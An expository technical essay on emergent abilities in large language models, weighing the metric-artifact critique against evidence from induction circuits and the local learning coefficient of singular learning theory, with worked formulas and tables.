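# Do Geometric Transitions Inside Neural Networks Answer the Metric-Artifact Critique of Emergent Abilities?

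## Sudden abilities, metrics and parameter space

Large language models sometimes seem to gain an ability all at once. Small models score about as well as guessing on a given test, and then a larger model of similar design scores well. Since 2022 researchers have called such abilities *emergent*, but they disagree about what the jumps mean. The network may have changed suddenly, or it may have improved gradually and the scoring rule may have produced the jump. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, offers a way to measure the shape of the error surface around a network's parameters without using test scores. Sudden changes in that shape may be a sign of sudden changes in the network.

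### Networks, loss and scores

A language model takes in text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The *per-token probability* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the long list of numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, while some of the models whose internals researchers study have only a few million.

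Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*. For one token the loss is the negative logarithm of the per-token probability, so a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. (With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.) The loss of the whole model is the average over many tokens:

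$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_w(t_i \mid \text{the tokens before } t_i)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all parameters, $t_i$ are the tokens of the text, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Another name for this quantity is the cross-entropy.

*Parameter space* has one axis for each parameter, so every possible setting $w$ of the network is a single point in it. The loss gives each point a height, forming a surface called the *loss landscape*. Training by gradient descent starts from a random point and takes many small steps downhill, each computed from a new batch of text. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, during training so they can later examine the network as it was at step 1,000 or step 50,000.

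Some changes to a network's parameters leave its loss unchanged. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ computes the same function at every point on the curve $ab = 6$, including $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$. *Degeneracy* is the extent of this freedom to change the parameters near a given point without changing the loss, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures it.

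A *model family* is a set of networks that share a design and differ in size. Within a family the loss falls with size in a regular way, and a formula that describes the fall is a *scaling law*. It is usually a power law,

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and the constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$ come from a fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in $N$ then shrinks the loss by the same factor. The amount of training text and the amount of computation matter too. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction: the loss improves in proportion if all of them grow together, and a shortage of one limits the gain. The regularity has commercial value, because a developer can estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for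 it.

Most users want to know whether a model can add numbers or answer exam questions, rather than what its loss is. They test this with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a *metric*, the rule that converts the model's outputs into a score. Exact String Match gives 1 point if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. Multiple Choice Grade gives 1 if the correct option received the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For a question with two possible answers, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the right answer, so lower is better. If a model's probability for the right answer to such a question rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its Multiple Choice Grade goes from 0 to 1, while its Brier score falls from about 0.30 to about 0.20. The Brier score is a *continuous metric*, meaning that a small change in the model's probabilities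 changes it only a little.

### Emergent abilities

The most widely used definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They count an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the steady improvement of smaller models. Performance stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale, by which they mean mainly the number of parameters and the computation spent on training, and then climbs well above it.

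Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identify two features of emergent abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The first is *sharpness*, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present in a single step. The second is *unpredictability*, meaning that nothing in the smaller models showed at what size the step would come. An ability could have either feature without the other. For example, it would be sharp but predictable if performance rose steeply at a model size that someone had forecast.

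Arithmetic is the standard example of a sudden ability. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters get three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model gets 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) originally reported 80.2% for the largest model. The same model solved every two-digit addition, which the 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half the time. Jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. On the MMLU exam, where chance is 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

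Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard these thresholds are to predict. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model of about the same size. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, so scale was enough in at least that case.

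However, the parameter count at which an ability appears can differ between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM scores above chance with 62 billion parameters, while two larger models, LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion, stay near chance. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate the effects of the two.

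A single ability can jump while the loss falls smoothly along a power law because the loss is an average over a huge variety of text. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of that text, so performance on it can change a great deal without visibly changing the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict from one day to the next than a seasonal average is. They say this matters in practice because, if a harmful ability can appear between one model size and the next, developers get little warning from tests on the smaller model.

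In their *metric-artifact critique*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the jumps come from scoring, because a nonlinear or discontinuous metric makes smooth improvement in a model's outputs look sudden. Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this critique, granting that exact matching on long answers can hide gradual progress. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks.

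Both sides of this argument look at model outputs. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, remark that the dispute "plays out entirely on benchmark curves". The definition of emergent abilities encourages this focus because it mentions only what models of different sizes can do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls the definition "too phenomenological" because it leaves out internal mechanisms. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to use the word more strictly, calling an ability emergent only if the network has formed a simpler internal organisation that explains the behaviour. There is little evidence of emergence by that standard. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, but according to Berti and colleagues, most have never been tested for such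 an organisation.

### The induction circuit

Researchers know the internal mechanism of one ability, completing repeated text, well and have watched it form during training. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model should predict "sat". It can do this without any information about cats, by finding the earlier "cat" and repeating what followed it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the circuit that does this in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer consists of layers, and its layers contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The *induction circuit* needs two heads in different layers:

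1. A *previous-token head*, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. An *induction head*, in a later layer, operates at the second "cat". It gives most weight to earlier positions that hold the information "preceded by cat", which leads it to the first "sat", and it raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

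These steps don't depend on which words are involved, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language can't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (*prefix matching*) and makes that token more probable (*copying*). Ordinary transformers with a single layer never develop induction heads because the second head needs the first head's output and so must be in a later layer.

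Induction heads formed quickly in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, appearing between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which for the large models was the first 1–2% of the run. In the same window the models became much better at *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measure this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, and stayed there for the rest of training. Even the overall loss curve shows a small bump during this window.

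The change made some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked the model's predictions of individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the window, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", a name the passage repeats, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". One would expect both effects from a mechanism that repeats earlier text.

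Olsson and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely form at the same time. First, they removed individual heads from small trained models. Removing the induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning, and in small attention-only models it eliminated almost all of it. Second, they changed the architecture so that a single head could use information about the preceding token directly, without a separate previous-token head. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

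Olsson and colleagues point out that the evidence for large models is mostly correlational, because they had few checkpoints and did not remove any heads. They also raise a rival explanation, that the window may be when a network first becomes able to chain operations across layers, which would produce induction heads and other sources of in-context learning at the same time. The causal case is therefore strong for small attention-only networks but much weaker for the large models in which most emergent abilities were reported.

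### Two questions

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) relate the induction circuit to the geometry of the loss landscape. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated its LLC at checkpoints throughout the run. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, without consulting any benchmark. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. They call results of this kind preliminary evidence of a fundamental link between degeneracy and the development of a network.

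If the link holds, it might settle some of the argument about emergent abilities, since no choice of benchmark metric can produce a change in the loss landscape. That depends on whether changes in degeneracy are evidence of *genuine* internal transitions, a term that needs defining, and on how one should match an internal transition to a jump on a benchmark.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that changes in behaviour and changes inside the network need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. They say it "remains an open question" which behavioural transitions reflect genuine internal change. A more basic obstacle to matching the two is that the published curves track different things. Wei and colleagues plot performance against scale, and each point is a separate network,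 whereas Hoogland and colleagues follow one small network through training. A jump between a 13-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model is therefore a difference between two finished networks, not a change that either underwent.

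## What the metric-artifact critique shows

Schaeffer and colleagues base their critique on a small mathematical model in which a family of networks improves smoothly with size, yet its test scores jump.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose the per-token loss of a model family follows the power law $L(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha < 0$. The probability $p$ of the correct token is then

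$$p(N) = \exp\left(-L(N)\right) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right).$$

As the number of parameters $N$ grows, the loss approaches zero and $p$ rises smoothly towards 1. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration and say their argument doesn't depend on that exact form.

Now suppose the answer to a question is $k$ tokens long and the metric gives credit only if all of them are right, as Exact String Match does. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

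$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^k = \exp\left(-k\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right).$$

A gentler metric is the *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. If the output has the right length, each of its $k$ tokens is wrong with probability $1-p$, and the expected distance is about

$$\text{Edit distance}(N) \approx k\,(1 - p(N)).$$

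For a five-token answer the two metrics give:

| Per-token probability $p$ | Loss per token (nats) | Accuracy $p^5$ | Edit distance $5(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each increase of 0.2 in $p$ removes one wrong token on average, but accuracy rises by 14 percentage points with the first increase and 42 with the second. Someone who had seen only the two weaker models would probably underestimate the third model's accuracy.

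The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. For example, a missed carry in a sum can make more than one digit wrong. They keep the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

In the accuracy formula, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape, because $k(N/c)^{\alpha}$ equals $(N/c')^{\alpha}$ with $c' = c\,k^{1/|\alpha|}$. The rise is no steeper per tenfold increase in size, but the flat stretch near zero moves into the range of sizes that researchers test, which is why the ability seems to be missing from the smaller models.

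GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this formula well. The scores of the two largest models, 8% and 80%, imply $\alpha \approx -0.93$. The formula then gives 0.9% for the next smaller model, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the reported score at about that size was 1%. Three scores are a weak test of a formula with two free constants, but they show that this famous jump can occur without a break in the power law. However, the power law has to be steep. The loss on the answer must shrink more than eightfold for every tenfold increase in model size, and the formula doesn't explain why it would.

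Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even when the answers are short, because Multiple Choice Grade is discontinuous. If the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps. This is the critique's explanation for the jumps on classification tasks, which Wei and colleagues had thought metrics could not fully explain.

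### Small test sets

A test with 100 questions can't register an accuracy between 0 and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the *resolution* of the test, and it equals one divided by the number of questions. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.25 gets about one five-token answer in a thousand right. On 100 questions it has a 90% chance of scoring exactly zero, the same score as a model that can't do the task at all. A shortage of large models can also make a gradual improvement across model sizes look like a single step, if nobody tested a model in between.

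Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer a question repeatedly until one answer passes, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts. They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and found that the small ones had success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, and that the rate rose steadily with size. On three tasks, plotting $\log(-\log(\text{success rate}))$ against $\log N$ gave nearly a straight line, as the accuracy formula implies.

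Hu and colleagues then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest model's score. On HumanEval, a test of writing code, they forecast 5.987% and measured 5.990%. Their other forecasts were less accurate, and the one for a quiz about films described in emoji was about a fifth too high. Still, these are forecasts of the pass rate itself. Hu and colleagues object to replacing a metric like exact match with a smoother one, because users care about exact match and can learn little about it from the smoother score. Their results support the critique's point about resolution without requiring a change of metric.

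### The 2023 tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. As the models got larger, accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits. Token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved gradually.

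They also generated more test questions, and every model then scored above chance, including the smallest. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^k$ does. These results fit the $p^k$ formula well, but four points can't establish that a curve is smooth, and they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where most of the increase happens.

The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks with published results for several model families. To search for jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues used an *emergence score*. With $y_i$ as the performance of the $i$-th smallest model in a family, its size is

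$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}},$$

with a minus sign if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. The score is high if the total change is much larger than the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate set of annotations made by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of these, Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match, accounted for over 92% of the cases. (The preprint used a smaller count, and Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article about it, gives 4 of 29.)

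Berti and colleagues object that the meta-analysis counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of just 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. This is a fair objection to the count of 5 in 39. It doesn't apply to the 92% figure, which comes from human judgement, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

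Rescoring the same outputs avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, a Google model family whose BIG-Bench outputs were public. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps disappeared when they applied the Brier score instead. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test, and say that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either.

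Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that some reported jumps are due to chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 90,000 combinations (they say about a million), and among so many curves, a few will probably jump just because of noise.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, a field in which they knew of no reports of emergent abilities. They first used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, for some cutoffs the networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images. They got similar curves from small convolutional networks that read handwritten digits,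 and from transformers that classify handwritten characters, when a transformer got credit only for classifying every image in a sequence correctly.

The image experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump. They can't show how often this happened in language models, because Schaeffer and colleagues picked metrics and cutoffs that would produce a jump.

### Smooth and predictable are different things

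According to the 2023 paper, a continuous metric makes performance both smooth and predictable. All three of its authors later found that this often fails on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced, question by question, the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

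The first quantity is the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. On the ARC Challenge, a science exam, its correlation with training computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the answers on offer lowered that figure to 40%. Switching from this ratio to the Brier score made almost no difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

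Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.03 to 0.04 and that of the only wrong option from 0.02 to 0.06. The right answer's share of their combined probability falls from 60% to 40%, so both the Brier score and the Multiple Choice Grade get worse even though the right answer has become more likely. A continuous metric can therefore remove the sharpness of an emergent ability while leaving much of its unpredictability.

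### A weak and a strong reading

The critique can mean two things. On the *weak reading*, the choice of metric is enough to explain the published curves, so the curves alone are no evidence of a sudden change in the networks. On the *strong reading*, the networks underwent no fundamental change.

The paper's wording supports both readings. With its main figure, it claims that the observed jumps do "not require fundamental changes in model family behavior", which is the weak reading. The abstract makes the stronger claim that emergent abilities appear due to the choice of metric "rather than due to fundamental changes in models with scale". The Stanford HAI article publicizing the paper makes even stronger claims. In it, Schaeffer says that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and the article concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling into artificial general intelligence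 by accident.

Later papers have used both readings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the critique as a reason to consider the suddenness of emergent abilities contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) interprets it to mean that many reported abilities come from metrics "rather than genuine phase transitions", and responds with continuous statistics that change abruptly during training. It calls these statistics internal, but they include word length and vocabulary, which are properties of text.

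The 2023 experiments support only the weak reading, because all of their data are model outputs or scores calculated from outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine the parameters, attention heads or internal activity of any language model, and they defined emergent abilities in terms of outputs alone.

More experiments of the same kind wouldn't help, because two networks with the same outputs get the same score under every metric. Imagine two model families whose per-token probabilities on addition are identical at every size. In one family, each larger model has memorised more sums. In the other, only models above a certain size have a procedure for carrying digits. The second family contains a fundamental change, but rescoring its answers can't reveal it.

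The strong reading follows from smooth outputs only if a sudden internal change would also cause a break in the per-token probabilities. The induction circuit is a reason to doubt this, since its formation left only a small bump in the overall loss curve. (The bump would be easier to see on repeated text, so this depends partly on which tokens one averages over.) Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, describes the opposite mismatch in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He and several co-authors trained networks to work out whether the number of ones at certain unknown positions is odd or even, which is called a parity problem. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly, while the weights on the relevant positions changed more gradually. Since the loss is a continuous metric, a jump in such a metric doesn't prove that the inside of the network changed suddenly.

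Schaeffer and colleagues write in their limitations section that their paper does not claim that large language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages. They discuss a rival explanation, in which the power law itself has breaks, and accept that both explanations could be true of different abilities. They add that they couldn't test several of the models with claimed emergent abilities, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because those models were private.

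### Do the jumps really disappear?

Berti and colleagues dispute even the weak reading for some tasks. They redrew the critique's plots for GPT-3 and found irregular steps under token edit distance, for example on additions with four- and five-digit answers. They also object that the plots meant to show smooth accuracy on larger test sets use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% between the last two models look modest. They consider this rise a significant jump and conclude that the emergent abilities have not disappeared.

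Berti and colleagues are right that "evaporate", the word in the original captions, is too strong. A user of the 175-billion-parameter model gets correct sums and a user of the 6.7-billion-parameter model mostly doesn't, and no choice of axis changes that. But the critique allows accuracy to rise quickly, as long as the rise follows from smooth improvement in the per-token probabilities. A climb from under 10% to nearly 100% is compatible with that, as the three-digit addition results were. The irregular steps are harder to judge because, with four models and no error bars on the redrawn curves, they could be noise or real departures from the formula. Berti and colleagues also rightly object that Schaeffer and colleagues claim a "qualitative" match between model and data without testing it statistically.

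They also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues use edit distance to find out whether the per-token probabilities improve gradually, not to test mathematical skill, so the size of the numerical error is irrelevant for their purpose.

Berti and colleagues also list tasks that jump under metrics with partial credit, such as converting English words into phonetic symbols. The evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who rescored three text-generation tasks with metrics including BLEU and ROUGE and still found jumps. BLEU and ROUGE give credit for words and phrases that the output shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that partial credit does not make a metric linear. For example, BLEU multiplies the scores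 for matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so a short output with no matching run of four can score zero even if every word is right. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a variant of ROUGE, fall sharply when the per-token error rises slightly. Jumps under these metrics are therefore weak evidence against the critique.

The same appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper contains better evidence. They plotted LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent. On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the usual score was still at chance, as the critique implies. On the three generative tasks, however, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the size where the score began to rise sharply, even though loss is a continuous metric. Similarly, on the three classification tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong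 answers eventually separated, and accuracy rose substantially as they did. One of these classification tasks had only 32 questions, so noise may have contributed.

An elbow is milder than a jump, but the choice of metric doesn't explain it. Berti and colleagues also cite two later studies in which abrupt changes remain under continuous metrics. One is by Du and colleagues, and the other trained many networks from different random seeds. The weak reading therefore holds for some well-known cases, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, but probably not for every reported ability.

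### Tasks with many steps

Barak accepts the mathematics of the critique but disputes the word "mirage". He compares a model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get gradually higher with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as they approach a metre. Both curves are correct, and someone who needs to get over the hurdle will care about the second.

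He argues that many real tasks have this character because they consist of steps that must all succeed. One mistake in a long chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it, so getting every step right is part of the task. If developers knew the steps, they could measure the success rate on each one in smaller models and multiply the rates. But nobody knows how to break many tasks into steps, especially before anyone has solved them. A developer might therefore forecast the next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

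This is a good argument that emergent abilities can be unpredictable in practice and important to users. It does not support the idea that networks change suddenly, since the athlete's muscles grow gradually. Barak's position fits the weak reading and explains why that reading is less reassuring than the publicity suggested.

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, looked for this effect on a task whose steps they did know. They wrote a program that generates questions about Korean holidays, calendars and ages, each with a worked solution of up to seven steps. Models trained with less than about $2 \cdot 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the five strongest models' accuracy at every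 intermediate step and failed only at the last. In one half of the benchmark the last step is a simple division, so the researchers doubt that a new ability appeared there and suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

Error accumulation is a plausible but incomplete explanation. If errors accumulate from step to step, predictions should get gradually worse along the chain. Son and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they had only 50 questions in each half of the benchmark and compared models from many different families.

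Hu and colleagues prove a result that limits how much multi-step tasks can explain. Suppose the success rate on each step $i$ follows the accuracy formula with its own constants, $\exp(-c_i N^{-\alpha_i})$. The success rate on the whole task is the product, and

$$\log\left(-\log(\text{success rate})\right) = \log \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}.$$

As a function of $\log N$, this is a straight line if all the $\alpha_i$ are equal. Otherwise it bends and progress slows relative to the line, because the steps that improve quickly eventually cause few errors and the ones that improve slowly hold back the whole task. Requiring many correct steps can delay success until models are large, but under these assumptions it can't make progress accelerate.

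Performance does accelerate on some tasks. Hu and colleagues measured eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in its prompt. Progress sped up relative to the straight line on five of them, and on the other three the smallest models succeeded too rarely to tell. The models were small and each task had only 20 test questions, but PassUntil had already dealt with most of the resolution problem, and the result concerns the rate of exact matches, so a test that records small successes as zero can't explain the acceleration.

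Hu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model may contain several circuits that can solve the same task, each improving at its own rate. If the best circuit determines the success rate, progress accelerates when a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one. A formula with two such circuits fitted the data better than the ordinary scaling law, though it also has more free constants. Hu and colleagues call this check superficial because they fitted a curve to outputs and did not look for the circuits.

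## Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on how a network's loss changes when its parameters change slightly. This makes it a different kind of measurement from rescoring the network's answers, which can't show how the network produces them. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models that violate the assumptions of classical statistics.

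### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is *regular* if it is *identifiable*, meaning that different parameters always give different probabilities, and its *Fisher information matrix* is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. It is positive definite if moving the parameters in any direction changes the probabilities at a nonzero rate. A model that fails either condition is *singular*.

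Fitting a straight line to noisy data is a regular problem, because any change to the slope or the intercept gives a different line. The toy network with factors $a$ and $b$ is singular, because it computes the same function everywhere on the curve $ab = 6$. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes the same contrast in terms of where training ends. The best parameters of a small classical model form an isolated point, and every step away from it worsens the fit, while a network with more parameters than it needs has a whole set of parameter values that fit the data exactly.

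Ordinary neural networks are singular too. Many contain ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is not positive definite at any nontrivial setting of the weights.

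This rescaling is possible throughout parameter space, so it can't be used to distinguish one moment of training from another. Other ways of changing the weights without changing the output depend on what the network has learned. For example, if a ReLU unit has three incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the incoming weights can vary freely while the outgoing weight is zero, because the unit contributes nothing. Once the network uses the unit, only the rescaling leaves the output unchanged. A network can therefore lose degeneracy as it acquires structure, and the LLC measures how much it loses.

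### The volume of low-loss parameters

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the *population loss* $L$, which is the average loss over all the data that could occur rather than over a finite training set. Draw a small ball around $w^*$ in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is less than $L(w^*) + \epsilon$. This volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written $\lambda(w^*)$, as the exponent in the law that $V(\epsilon)$ follows as $\epsilon$ goes to 0:

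$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that exceeds 1 when several directions tie in setting the exponent. For example, *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) gives $m = 2$ for the loss $u^2v^2$. If $m = 1$, dividing the tolerance by 16 divides the volume by $16^{\lambda}$. A lower LLC means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the point is more degenerate.

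Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters each. The first loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, a round bowl with its minimum at the origin. The points with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so

$$V(\epsilon) = \pi\epsilon, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The second loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$. It arises, for example, if a toy network multiplies its input by $w_1$, then by $w_2$, then by $w_2$ again, and the correct output is always zero. Every point on either axis has zero loss, so the low-loss region is a cross with arms that narrow away from the centre. To find its area within the square where both parameters lie between $-1$ and $1$, fix $w_1$ and ask how far $w_2$ can go. The loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $|w_2| < \epsilon^{1/4}/\sqrt{|w_1|}$, and the edge of the square also limits $|w_2|$ to 1. Integrating over $w_1$ gives

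$$V(\epsilon) = 4\int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon^{1/4}}{\sqrt{w_1}}\right) dw_1 = 8\,\epsilon^{1/4} - 4\,\epsilon^{1/2}.$$

For small tolerances the first term dominates, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Dividing the tolerance by 16 divides the first area by 16 and the second by about 2:

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Area for $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Area for $w_1^2 w_2^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.000314 | 0.760 |
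| 1/160,000 | 0.0000196 | 0.390 |
| 1/2,560,000 | 0.00000123 | 0.198 |

The LLC can also be interpreted in terms of bits. Picking out a region that fills half of the ball takes one bit of information, a quarter takes two, and in general the number of bits is $-\log_2$ of the fraction filled. Halving a small tolerance therefore adds $\lambda$ bits. That is one bit for the round bowl and a quarter of a bit for the second loss, where the tolerance has to fall sixteenfold to add a full bit. In this interpretation, a network with a low LLC is simple in the sense that its parameters can be specified with little precision.

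The word "local" matters because points with the same loss can have different LLCs. For example, the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Near $(1,0)$ it behaves like $w_2^4$, so $\lambda = 1/4$, and near $(0,1)$ it behaves like $w_1^2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

### Effective parameters

In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss near its minimum is approximately quadratic in every direction. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$ and the LLC is $d/2$.

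If the loss is quadratic in only $d'$ directions and flat in the others, the LLC is $d'/2$. Murfet and colleagues therefore call $2\lambda$ the only geometrically meaningful count of the effective parameters near a point, although it need not be a whole number. They cite Watanabe's theorem that a singular model's learning coefficient is at most $d/2$ if some parameter setting reproduces the true probabilities exactly.

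If the rest of the network stays fixed, the unused ReLU unit from before contributes one half to the LLC, because the loss rises quadratically when the unit's outgoing weight moves away from zero and doesn't depend on small changes to the incoming weights. When the unit is in use, three of its four directions affect the function, so it contributes $3/2$. Using the unit therefore raises the LLC of this part of the network by 1 without changing the number of parameters.

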